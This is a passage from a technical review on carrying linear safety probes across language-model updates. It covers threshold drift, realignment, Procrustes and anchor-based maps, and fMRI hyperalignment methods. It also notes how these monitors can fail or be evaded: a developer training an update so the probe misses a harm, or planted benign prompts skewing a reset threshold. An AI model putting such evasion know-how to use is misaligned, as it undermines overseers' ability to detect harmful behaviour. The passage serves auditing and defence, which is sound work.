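The studies disagree partly because Tsatsos reported average losses, while Duan counted how often a loss passed a limit. The typical loss in Duan's LoRA comparisons was 0.037, below the limit for a big drop, but there was a long tail of much worse cases. Even that typical loss is more than three times the largest average loss on XSTest in Tsatsos's study.

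The choice of concept explains more of the difference between the two studies. Duan's refusal probe used the same XSTest prompts as Tsatsos's harm probe, and it was the only one of Duan's probes that hardly ever failed, so the studies nearly agree on these similar concepts. Their disagreement comes mostly from Duan's results on personal information, which Tsatsos did not test.

The choice of layer also matters. Tsatsos used the layer that worked best on the base model, whereas Duan included six fixed layers wherever the old probe reached an AUC of 0.75. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) reused probes for harmful prompts across 16 updates between publicly released models. The AUC changed by at most 0.006 at the layer chosen on the old model, but fell by up to 0.106 at other layers.

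The kind of update is the hardest factor to assess. The two studies suggest that LoRA does more damage to an old probe than distillation on 800,000 examples, so the amount of training is evidently a poor guide. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained a probe at step 200,000 of pretraining to predict whether a model will answer correctly, and the probe still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint.

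These factors do not explain everything. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also used XSTest. Shire and Kim report that the ordinary probes in that paper lost 0.05 to 0.10 in AUC, averaged over layers, after LoRA training on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The median loss in Shire and Kim's own LoRA experiments was about 0.01. The two sets of experiments used different models, data and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim do not explain why the losses differed. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, a good result for one concept and one update is weak evidence that a probe will work for another concept or update.

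### A steady AUC with a broken threshold

Shire and Kim found that real model updates often make a probe fail at its old threshold even when its AUC barely changes. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, then froze the threshold and the probe. In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

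A simple calculation reproduces this. Suppose the benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If the update raises every benign score by 1.3, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of benign prompts exceed it. If the harmful scores also rise by 1.3, the order of the prompts stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change.

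The same model also predicts the change in detection. If harmful and benign scores have the same spread, an AUC of 0.917 puts their averages 1.96 standard deviations apart. The share of harmful prompts above the threshold should then rise from 36% to 82%. Shire and Kim measured a rise from 40% to 79%. The monitor was no worse at separating harmful prompts from benign ones, but it flagged more of both, and false alarms rose fifteenfold.

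A shift in the average score usually doesn't fully explain a change in the false-positive rate. If the benign scores keep their mean but their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.3, the threshold of 2.33 is 1.79 standard deviations above the mean and flags 3.7% of them. In Shire and Kim's first set of comparisons, the shift alone accounted for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 27% of the cases where the false-positive rate had clearly moved. The shift and the change in spread together did so in 86%.

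Across the 18 comparisons at the chosen layer, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and stayed within a factor of two in seven. In the remaining comparison, an update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of the Mistral chat model, it fell by more than 90%. Detection also fell, from 74% of harmful prompts to 37%, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. Lost detection is more dangerous than extra false positives because operators soon notice a flood of false alarms, while a monitor that misses harmful prompts appears to be working normally.

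Duan's criteria, which use only AUC, would have passed all 18. When Shire and Kim extended the comparison to many layers, a rule based on those criteria detected about 2% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved.

The content of a fine-tune seems to influence how far the threshold drifts. Shire and Kim trained LoRA versions of Mistral-7B on general instructions and on safety data. After 25 steps, the average benign activation had moved 29 units with the general data and 51 with one safety dataset, measured in standard deviations of the individual coordinates. Both movements were nearly perpendicular to the probe, with cosines of −0.001 and 0.04. The movement along the probe's direction (length times cosine) was therefore −0.04 units for the general data and 2.1 for the safety data. Even a cosine of 0.04 is enough to make a threshold inaccurate if the movement is long.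 Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes benign prompts towards the harmful side of the probe, but they had only one training run for each dataset and length of training.

Shire and Kim summarize several studies that appeared anonymously in October 2026 and reached similar conclusions. One followed probes through the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and found that the ranking of prompts held up, but a threshold set for 5% false positives drifted. It drifted less when the starting model was already a chat model. Another compared frozen and refit probes on OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B and found that most of the gap between them had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this. It compared directions for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested)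 and found cosines of only 0.72 and 0.83 between the base and later versions of two Olmo models, but at least 0.998 among the later versions.

Shire and Kim's results do not settle whether the first stage is the cause. Eight of their ten failures with excess alarms came from a set made up almost entirely of updates from base to chat models, but they also gave the chat models in that set plain text instead of their usual format. In OLMo-2, the false-positive rate rose nearly sixfold from the base model to supervised fine-tuning and barely changed over the two later steps, but the prompt format also changed at that first step.

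### Repairing a probe and its threshold

The simplest repair is to keep a set of benign prompts, run them through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags the desired share of them. This requires no new labels. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 stored prompts, the false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Counting how many stored prompts exceed the old threshold also shows whether a repair is needed. This check detected 94% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and gave a false alarm in 11% of the others.

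Resetting the threshold fixes only the false-positive rate. After the Mistral-7B update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before it. The auditor would need labelled harmful prompts to detect this drop. The stored prompts must also resemble the benign traffic the monitor will face, and there must be enough of them. A 1% threshold based on 1,000 prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, thresholds set on 100 benign prompts for a 5% false-positive rate produced rates of 4% to 9% on new prompts. Someone must also protect the stored set from tampering, because a few planted prompts with very high scores would push the threshold above most harmful prompts' scores.

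Setting the threshold from live traffic instead of a stored set avoids some of these problems. One method finds the old threshold's rank among recent scores and places the new threshold at the same rank after the update. This works as long as the share of harmful prompts in the traffic stays constant. But when Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, the method treated the extra harmful prompts as drift and set the threshold too high, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

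If the AUC has dropped, a new threshold is not enough, because it doesn't change how the probe ranks examples. Duan's remedy, realignment, runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 comparisons, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all 111 by a lenient standard, which required recovering half of the lost AUC or ending above 0.70. The actual recoveries were better than this standard required. Probes for personal information had an AUC of 0.855 before the update, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 after realignment. Maps fitted to deliberately mismatched prompts made the probes perform worse, so the improvement depended on the correspondence between the two models.

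However, realignment doesn't reliably restore a threshold. Shire and Kim tested two types of map on 27 updates each. With a regularised least-squares map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 on all 27, and with a rotation it did so on 13. One of the anonymous studies found that realigned probes sometimes did worse than the frozen ones. Alpman and Altun also found that better alignment between models did not mean better probe transfer. An auditor therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate after realigning, and probably reset the threshold.

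Bakker and Louizos train the probe on the angles between each prompt's activation and the activations of a few hundred anchors, which avoids the need to fit a map. Rotating the whole space leaves these angles unchanged, so it does not affect the probe's output. These probes degraded less than ordinary ones after model updates. They can still fail when the arrangement of the prompts' activations changes, and Bakker and Louizos report cases where a transferred probe did poorly even though a probe trained on the new model could read the property well.

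The developer of an update can train the model so that the probe misses a particular kind of harm while checks without labels show nothing wrong. An auditor who cannot rule this out needs labelled harmful prompts that the developer has never seen.

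## Mapping one model's activations onto another's with Procrustes

Realigning a model with its parent often corrects only a small change, but between models trained from different starting weights, a probe is useless without a map from one model's activations to the other's. Bakker and Louizos confirmed this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. On trivia questions, each model's probes had an average AUC of 0.48 on the other, no better than guessing. Procrustes alignment can supply the map. It uses a few hundred unlabelled texts to find the rotation that best aligns the old model's activations with the new model's. The auditor then applies the same rotation to the probe.

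### Finding the best rotation

The auditor runs the same anchors through both models and records one activation per anchor from each. Let aᵢ be the old model's activation on anchor i, and bᵢ the new model's. The calculation has four steps:

1. Centre both sets, by subtracting the average of the a's from every aᵢ and the average of the b's from every bᵢ.
2. Form the cross-product matrix M = Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ. Its entry in row j and column k multiplies coordinate j in the new model by coordinate k in the old one, and adds up the products over all anchors.
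3. Take the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations or reflections) and S is diagonal. The numbers on its diagonal, s₁, s₂ and so on, are the singular values, and none is negative.
4. Discard S. The answer is R = UVᵀ.

To see why this works, expand the total squared error:

Σ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖² = Σ‖aᵢ‖² + Σ‖bᵢ‖² − 2 Σ bᵢ·Raᵢ

A rotation preserves lengths, so the first two sums are the same for every R, and the best R is the one that makes the last sum largest. Substituting the decomposition of M turns that sum into

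Σ bᵢ·Raᵢ = s₁z₁₁ + s₂z₂₂ + …

where the z's are the diagonal entries of Z = UᵀRV. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and R = UVᵀ. Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966. Neuroscientists repeat the same steps over many people to build a common space for brain responses.

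A probe with weights w and offset b then becomes a probe with weights Rw. If μ_A and μ_B are the averages subtracted in step 1, its score for a new activation y is

(Rw)·(y − μ_B) + w·μ_A + b

Only the first term depends on the input, so the carried probe costs as little to run as the original.

### A worked example

Suppose an old model of width 2 maps four anchors to (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the new model's space is the old one rotated by 30°. The new model then maps them to about (1.73, 1), (−1.73, −1), (−0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Both sets already have a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing.

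The matrix M has the rows (6.93, −1) and (4, 1.73). It is the product of a 30° rotation and a diagonal matrix whose entries, 8 and 2, are the singular values of M. These values describe only how widely the anchors are spread, with 2² + (−2)² = 8 along the first axis and 1² + (−1)² = 2 along the second. Replacing both values with 1 leaves the 30° rotation, whose rows are (0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87).

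Although none of the anchors involved harmfulness, this rotation carries the harmfulness direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier toy model to (0.12, 0.99). The average harmful request was at (4, 3) and is now at (1.96, 4.60), and the carried probe gives it the same score as before, 4.8.

### Unequal widths and missing directions

Textbook Procrustes needs paired examples and two spaces of the same dimension, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists both requirements among the method's drawbacks. The method extends easily to spaces of different dimensions. For a map from Qwen3-4B to Gemma-4-12B, M has 3,840 rows and 2,560 columns, and it still has a singular value decomposition. One keeps the columns of U and V whose singular values are clearly above zero and multiplies them as before. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses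 rectangular maps of this kind to move the effects of fine-tuning between models. Such a map preserves distances within the part of the old space it keeps and sends everything else to zero.

The number of anchors limits how much of the mapping the data can determine. With only (2, 0) and (−2, 0) as anchors, the toy example would have singular values of 8 and 0, and the data would not determine where the second axis goes. After centring, 600 anchors span at most 599 of Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions.

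The directions that the anchors leave undetermined matter little for the activations. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) used 750 claims to align activations for other languages with those for English, in models of width 3,072 or more. The undetermined directions accounted for at most 1.7% of a new activation, and filling them in differently changed the AUC by less than 0.001. But a probe can depend more heavily on such directions. Alpman and Altun estimated that using only 600 anchors reduced the best achievable agreement between carried and refit probes by 10.5% for harmful requests and 30.4% for the difficulty of maths problems.

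### Why a good fit on the anchors proves little

Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. An unconstrained linear map W can also stretch and skew the space, so it can match a few anchors exactly even when the models are unrelated. Suppose the old model places two anchors at (2, 0) and (0, 1), and an unrelated model places them at (5, −3) and (−1, 7). The matrix W with columns (2.5, −1.5) and (−1, 7) maps both anchors exactly, so only a third input can reveal that the map is wrong. If the old model places that input at (2, 1), W predicts (4, 4), but the unrelated model could have placed it anywhere.

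W can also perfectly fit any set of linearly independent anchors, as long as there are no more anchors than dimensions. Between two models of width 4,096, W has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, while 600 anchors impose only 2.5 million conditions. The fit would be perfect even if someone had shuffled the pairs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) similarly proved that a similarity score that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as there are examples, provided the examples are linearly independent. They recommend scores that ignore only rotations and uniform changes of scale.

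A rotation is harder to overfit because it cannot change the distances between anchors, but it can still overfit. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so two unrelated sets of them have almost the same arrangement, and a rotation can nearly align them. For 600 pairs of random vectors of width 4,096, the best rotation gives an average cosine of about 0.96 between paired vectors, but the same rotation would give an average of zero on new pairs.

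An auditor should therefore judge any map on inputs that weren't used to fit it. The rotations in Alpman and Altun's study reached a cosine of 0.60 on held-out sentences, which is much stronger evidence of shared structure than the 0.96 they reached on the anchors.

### Carrying probes between six models

Several studies find that a rotation captures much of what separately trained networks share. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that small transformers trained from different random initializations differ by what looks like a random rotation, and that a rotation fitted on one batch of activations can transfer SAE dictionaries between them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used models each trained on a single language. The nearest activation in the other model was the correct counterpart 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time after a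 Procrustes rotation.

Alpman and Altun ran the most detailed test on probes. They used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo), and carried probes from each model to each of the others, giving 30 ordered pairs. The anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset with no connection to safety. The table compares the carried probes with probes trained on the new model. "Kept" is the share of the AUC's excess over 0.5 that remains after the move, and the AUCs are for the first 12 pairs.

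| Property of the input | Trained on new model | Carried | Kept, first 12 pairs | Kept, other 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request is harmful (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Request is unsafe (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Maths problem is hard (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Statement is true (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The other 18 pairs all involve Llama or OLMo, which the authors added later, so the results don't come only from tuning the method to the first four models. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, XSTest probes carried over from another model caught 81% of unsafe requests, compared with 86% for probes trained on the new model.

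Transfer was much weaker for sycophancy, where the probe had to predict whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for probes based on the difference of averages, and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes.

Errors can also build up when an auditor follows a concept through several models. Alpman and Altun carried probes from one model to a second and then to a third, fitting each map on different sentences. The median chain kept 96% to 99.9% of the above-chance AUC of a direct transfer, but the worst kept only 47%. They also carried probes from several families to the same target and averaged them, which closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap on three of the four properties.

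A carried probe is still a poor substitute for labels. It was worth no more than about four labelled examples on XSTest, 19 on harmful requests, 21 on truthfulness and 57 on maths. An auditor with a hundred labels should refit the probe. The carried probe instead tests whether the new model arranges the concept in the same way relative to everything else.

### Maps that fit better and transfer worse

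Alpman and Altun also tried five maps that were more flexible than the plain rotation. All five fitted held-out anchors better but produced worse probes. The AUCs below are averages over the four properties in the previous table, with 600 anchors.

| Map | Cosine on held-out anchors | AUC of carried probes |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation | 0.60 | 0.878 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 0.853 |
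| Whitened rotation (equalises the spread along every direction first) | 0.68 | 0.851 |
| Ridge regression (a linear map with a penalty on large weights) | 0.71 | 0.846 |
| Kernel ridge regression (a non-linear version) | 0.71 | 0.827 |
| Neural network alone | 0.67 | 0.812 |

A shortage of anchors does not explain this. With 20,000 anchors, the ridge map's cosine rose to 0.80 and the rotation's only to 0.65, but the rotation still gave better probes (AUC 0.89 against 0.87).

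The problem is clearest in ridge regression, which changes a probe's direction by shrinking some axes more than others. Ridge regression minimises the error on the anchors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Along a direction where the anchors' squared spread is s, the penalty multiplies the map by s / (s + λ). In the toy example the spreads are 8 and 2, so λ = 2 scales the first axis to 0.8 of its length and the second to 0.5. This turns the probe (0.6, 0.8) into (0.48, 0.40) before the rotation is applied, leaving its direction off by 13°.

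The distortion was far greater in the real models. With 20,000 anchors, the shrinkage factor was 0.88 for the quarter of directions with the most variance and 0.12 for the quarter with the least. These factors would rotate the toy probe by 43°.

This shrinkage is sensible for reconstructing ordinary text, because the top quarter of directions held 97% of the anchors' variance and errors in the rest hardly matter. But about 20% of the truthfulness probe and 40% of the maths probe (measured by squared length) lay outside that quarter. A rotation doesn't shrink any of the directions it maps. With 20,000 anchors, the probes it carried over had an average cosine of 0.43 with the direction trained on the new model, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for the flexible maps.

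Some of the rotation's poorer fit is also harmless. Adding a single scale factor for the whole space, which cannot change an AUC, closed 41% to 45% of the rotation's gap in explained variance. In the study of single-language models, which used a different task, the rotation also fit worse than an unconstrained linear map, with an average squared error of 0.69 compared with 0.44, but it was better at finding the right counterpart.

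The choice of probe matters for a similar reason. High-variance directions in activations match much better across models than low-variance ones. Logistic regression relies heavily on low-variance directions when they help on the old model, while the difference of averages does not. On XSTest, logistic probes carried over to another model reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.97 for difference-of-averages probes. Tuning a probe on the old model can therefore make it transfer less well. On TruthfulQA, Alpman and Altun let a probe rely on low-variance directions and increased its training set from 30 to 300 examples. Its AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.89 on its own model but fell from 0.72 to 0.62 on the others.

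These results may help explain a weaker result from another study. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a small independent study of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, transferred probes from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B using ridge and low-rank linear maps fitted on 10,000 general texts. With the best map, the probe for sports news reached 71% accuracy, but the sentiment probe stayed near chance. Between two Llama models, the sports probe reached 97%. The study did not use a rotation for the Gemma–Qwen pair because the two models' activations differ in width. Small models may also have less in common, and no one has separated the two explanations.

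### Choosing the anchor texts

Anchors need no labels, but they should cover the kind of text the probe will run on. Alpman and Altun replaced the SQuAD sentences with an equal mix of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten languages. With 600 anchors, this made almost no difference to the four main properties. But for prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), it raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.89 when the test prompts came from a different dataset than the training prompts. With 5,000 SQuAD sentences, the AUC was 0.85. Most of the improvement came from the dialogue and the non-English text.

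Unlabelled anchors from the probe's own domain raised the average over the four main properties from 0.88 to 0.90, and TruthfulQA from 0.81 to 0.86, although part of the TruthfulQA gain came from using the same question template as the test. Prompts resembling the old probe's training data therefore make good anchors for an audit, as long as none of them appear in the test.

Fitting the rotation on harmful requests can hide a change in how the new model treats them, though an unconstrained map could hide more of it. An auditor checking whether a concept has moved should therefore fit a second map on neutral text and compare the two.

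### Describing inputs by their distances to anchors

The anchor-based probes described earlier, which need no map, build on an older method. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input x by its cosine similarity to each of k anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

Each model computes its own activations for the anchors, so the third number is always the similarity to anchor 3, whatever the model's width. A probe trained on these k numbers can run on any model that has processed the anchors.

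With anchors at (2, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (4, 3) has the relative representation (0.8, 0.6), which lists its cosine similarity with each anchor. Rotating or rescaling the space leaves both cosines unchanged, but shifting it does not. If the new model adds (0, 3) to every activation, including the anchors, the representation becomes (1, 0.83), so centring the activations first is usually worthwhile.

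Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which different teams had trained on different text. For each word in one set, they ranked the words in the other set by similarity and scored how high the same word appeared, with 1 meaning always first. The score was 0 in the original coordinates. With 300 random words as anchors, it was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other.

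Bakker and Louizos extended the method to language models by joining the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, which removes the need to match layers between models. They drew 300 or 600 anchors from each task's training data. Their main experiments covered six models for trivia and safety and four for maths. The figures below compare probes carried over from another model with probes of the same kind trained on the new model.

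| What the probe predicts | Above-chance AUC kept |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model will choose (trivia) | 99.1% |
| Which answer is correct (trivia) | 90.7% |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe | 85.0% |
| Whether the model's maths solution will be correct | 88.1% |

The source probe used for each new model was the one that worked best on the other models with labels. Without that selection, the AUC for unsafe replies on the BeaverTails dataset was 0.81 instead of 0.86. The practical loss is larger than the AUC suggests. At 10% false positives, the selected probes caught 64% of unsafe BeaverTails replies, while probes trained on the new model caught 82%.

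The method tolerates mismatched anchors well. When Bakker and Louizos hid the anchor pairings and matched anchors between models using only their pairwise distances, they recovered just 21% of the pairs, but the probes kept more than 90% of their AUC. Increasing the number of anchors from 100 to 400 made little difference on most tasks.

### How the two methods compare

Alpman and Altun compared the all-layer method with a rotation on their own six models, using the same 600 SQuAD anchors for both. Over the four main properties, logistic probes reached an AUC of 0.71 when carried by the all-layer method and 0.82 when carried by a rotation. Difference-of-averages probes carried by a rotation reached 0.88. On XSTest, at a 5% false positive rate, the logistic probes caught 6% of unsafe requests with the all-layer method and 51% with a rotation.

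Part of the shortfall comes from joining the layers, because activations have different lengths at different depths and the long ones mostly determine the angles. Rescaling the activations from every layer to the same length raised the all-layer method's AUC from 0.71 to 0.74, which is still well below the rotation's.

The comparison doesn't show which method is better overall, because Bakker and Louizos designed theirs for anchors from the task itself. Distances to encyclopaedic sentences may contain little information about what separates a harmful request from a harmless one. This affects a rotation less, since it uses the anchors only to match the models' axes and then uses the new activation directly. For an auditor with only neutral text, the evidence clearly favours the rotation. No one has yet run both methods on the same models with anchors from the task.

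The two studies also seem to disagree about whether probes for a model's own behaviour transfer between models. Bakker and Louizos's probes for unsafe replies and correct solutions kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC, while the sycophancy probes kept at most 75%. A likely reason is that some behaviour depends mostly on the prompt. Most models solve easy maths problems and fail hard ones, so a probe that detects difficulty will predict success in all of them. Whether a model gives in to a user's opinion depends more on its training.

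### What a failed transfer can mean

When a carried probe fails, there are three main suspects: the map may be bad, the concept may have moved, or the two models may behave differently on the same prompts. Alpman and Altun found a way to isolate the last of these in their sycophancy experiment. They took prompts in which the user's opinion went against both models' own answers and measured three AUCs, averaged over 12 pairs:

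- The old probe, on the old model's activations, predicting the old model's behaviour: 0.913.
- The same scores, used to predict the new model's behaviour: 0.800.
- The carried probe, on the new model's activations, predicting the new model's behaviour: 0.798.

The second measurement uses no map and no activations from the new model, yet it already shows almost all of the loss. This is because the models gave in to the user on different prompts, with their behaviour matching on only 70% of prompts. Transferring the probe to the new model added a further 0.002 to the loss.

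This result does not hold everywhere. Disagreement in behaviour explained only 31% of the loss on all 300 test prompts, and half of it with logistic probes on the first set of prompts. The experiment covered only 32 claims and four models. Still, an auditor can repeat the test whenever both models have run on the same prompts, and should do so before concluding that a behavioural concept such as sycophancy or deception has moved.

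When a label depends only on the input, as the correct answer to a question does, differences in the models' behaviour cannot explain why a probe fails to transfer. Bakker and Louizos found such a failure in Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 56% of two-choice TruthfulQA questions correctly. Probes for the correct answer from all five other models performed near chance on it, although a probe trained on the model itself worked well. Either the map was poor or the model represents the correct answer differently. The second explanation is likelier because carried probes worked for most of the other models with the same anchors. More generally, the less accurately a model answered a set of questions, the worse other models' probes did on that model.

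The auditor can distinguish a bad map from a moved concept by using the same map to transfer probes for several unrelated concepts. If those probes fail too, the map is probably bad, and using more anchors or anchors closer to the task may fix it. If those probes work and a refit probe can still read the concept of interest, the concept has probably moved.

These checks matter for interpreting one failure in the same study. Transferred probes for whether a maths solution would be correct had an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while probes trained on that model reached 0.79. Trivia probes transferred successfully to GPT-OSS-20B, but they don't show that the map used for the maths probes was sound, because they used different anchors and read a different position in the text. GPT-OSS-20B may also solve different problems from the source models. Scoring the source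 models' probes against GPT-OSS-20B's record of right and wrong solutions would show how much of the failure this difference explains.

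## Common spaces for many subjects: hyperalignment and shared response models

A rotation aligns only two models, so comparing 20 versions pair by pair would take 190 rotations. A simpler method is to map all 20 into one common space, train a single probe there, and map the probe back to each version. Neuroscientists have built such spaces since 2011 to compare brain activity across people.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Software can warp every brain onto a standard anatomical template, so that a given voxel sits in the same place in everyone. This aligns the coarse layout, such as areas that respond more to faces than to houses, but not the finer activity patterns that distinguish one animal species from another. *Hyperalignment*, a review of the field by Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), reports that the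 distances between the patterns for different stimuli are still similar from person to person. Rotating a person's patterns does not change these distances.

The two fields correspond as follows.

| Brain imaging | Model auditing |
|---|---|
| Person | Model version |
| Voxel | Coordinate of the activation |
| Moment of the film | Prompt |
| Alignment by anatomy | Comparing coordinate with coordinate, as a frozen probe does |
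| Classifier trained on other people | Probe trained on other versions |
| Classifier trained on the same person | Refit probe |

### Hyperalignment step by step

Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, scanned 21 people while they watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They took 2,205 scans of each person, one every three seconds, and used 500 voxels per hemisphere from the ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Their method, hyperalignment, applies the Procrustes rotation repeatedly:

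1. Rotate the second person's data onto the first person's and average the two.
2. Rotate the third person's data onto that average, and continue with each remaining person, always using the average of those already aligned.
3. Rotate everyone's data onto the resulting group average, then compute a new average.
4. Find the rotation that takes each person's original data onto this final average, and keep it for all later data.

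To test the result, they fitted the rotations on one half of the film and cut the other half into 18-second segments. A segment counted as identified if a person's response to it correlated better with the other people's average response to that segment than with their average response to any of more than 1,000 other segments. They also applied rotations fitted on the whole film to separate scans of the same people looking at still images.

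| What the classifier identifies | Chance | Aligned by anatomy | Hyperaligned | Trained on the person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-second film segment | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| One of seven kinds of face or object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| One of six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

On the still images, a classifier trained on other people did as well as one trained on the person being tested. Haxby and colleagues also predicted the location of a person's face-selective area from other people's data alone, by projecting those data through the common space into that person's voxels. An auditor would project a harmfulness direction found in earlier versions of a model into a new version in the same way.

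### The shared response model

Hyperalignment gives the common space as many dimensions as there are voxels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, proposed a smaller one. If Xᵢ is person i's data, with a row for each voxel and a column for each moment of the film, their model is

Xᵢ ≈ WᵢS

S is a set of k time courses that everyone shares. Wᵢ has one column per time course, which holds that person's spatial pattern for it. The columns of Wᵢ are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The fit minimises the total squared error over all m people by alternating two updates:

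- Keep the maps fixed and average everyone's projected data: S = (1/m) Σ WᵢᵀXᵢ.
- Keep S fixed and find each person's Wᵢ by Procrustes, with XᵢSᵀ as the cross-product matrix.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have two voxels and share one time course, (2, −1, −1). Ann's first voxel follows it exactly and her second stays at 0. Bob's voxels follow it at 0.6 and 0.8 times its strength, giving (1.2, −0.6, −0.6) and (1.6, −0.8, −0.8). If the fit starts from the wrong guess that both people use only their first voxel, the average of those two voxels is S = (1.6, −0.8, −0.8). Multiplying Bob's data X by Sᵀ gives (2.88, 3.84), and scaling this to length 1 gives the correct map, W = (0.6, 0.8), so the next average is the true time course.

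The error has to be measured in each person's own voxels. Chen and colleagues also tried measuring it in the shared space, by minimising the differences between WᵢᵀXᵢ and S. This reduced the training error but also reduced accuracy on new data. The toy example shows how this can happen. With the maps (0, 1) for Ann and (0.8, −0.6) for Bob, both projected time courses are zero throughout, so the error is zero even though the shared response contains no information.

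Adding another person requires only the second update, with S held fixed. An auditor can therefore add a new model version to an existing space without refitting the old versions, if the new version processes the same prompts.

### How many dimensions to share

A small k averages out noise and idiosyncrasies, but if k is too small, the model also loses real distinctions. Chen and colleagues therefore tested each k on film segments left out of the fit. In another test, they divided 16 viewers of an episode of *Sherlock* into two groups, fitted a model to each group's responses to half of the episode, and compared the groups' average responses to the other half. The correlation with 50 dimensions was 33% higher than after blurring the brain images, the traditional remedy for misalignment, but with all 813 dimensions it was no higher than after blurring.

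The right number of dimensions also depends on the task. In the 2011 study, 35 dimensions identified film segments almost as well as the full space (68.3% against 70.6%). Twelve dimensions chosen from the face and object data were enough for faces and objects (67.7%), but accuracy was only 55.0% on animals and 50.1% on film segments. In *The individualized neural tuning model*, a later method, accuracy was stable between 100 and 300 dimensions. An auditor who chooses k by average performance on ordinary prompts could therefore discard a rare concept. Checking a probe for that concept at several values of k would reveal the loss.

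### Which method works best

Chen and colleagues used a stricter test than the original, in which everyone tested had also helped to build the common space. They left one person out, built the space from the others' responses to half the film, and used the left-out person's responses to the same half to find that person's map. They then tried to identify segments of the other half from that person's responses. The shared response model beat hyperalignment, anatomical alignment and two standard dimensionality reduction methods on all three film datasets.

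An independent comparison by Bazeille and colleagues (2021) had a similar result. According to *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* (Andreella, Finos and Lindquist, 2022), it found that the shared response model and optimal transport both outperformed hyperalignment within single brain regions. Optimal transport matches each voxel to a weighted set of similar voxels in the other brain.

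Michalke (2025), in *Functional Inter Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment*, tested classifiers that distinguished function words from content words using a held-out person's brain activity. Accuracy was 0.638 and 0.637 with two dimensionality-reduction methods, 0.611 with hyperalignment and 0.508 with anatomical alignment, where chance was 0.5. Using functional alignment at all seems to matter much more than which functional method is used. The small gap between hyperalignment and the other two functional methods may not come from the spaces themselves, because the held-out person's data was mapped into the space by rotation for hyperalignment and by regression for the other two.

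### Results that depend on the order of subjects

Hyperalignment starts from one person and adds the others in turn. For 21 people there are 21! possible orders, and each gives different axes. When Andreella and colleagues reordered 31 film viewers 100 times, the accuracy of identifying film segments varied with a standard deviation of only 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the brain region. They also tested generalized Procrustes analysis, which aligns everyone to a common average and repeats until the average settles. Its accuracy varied about as much when they randomly rotated the starting reference.

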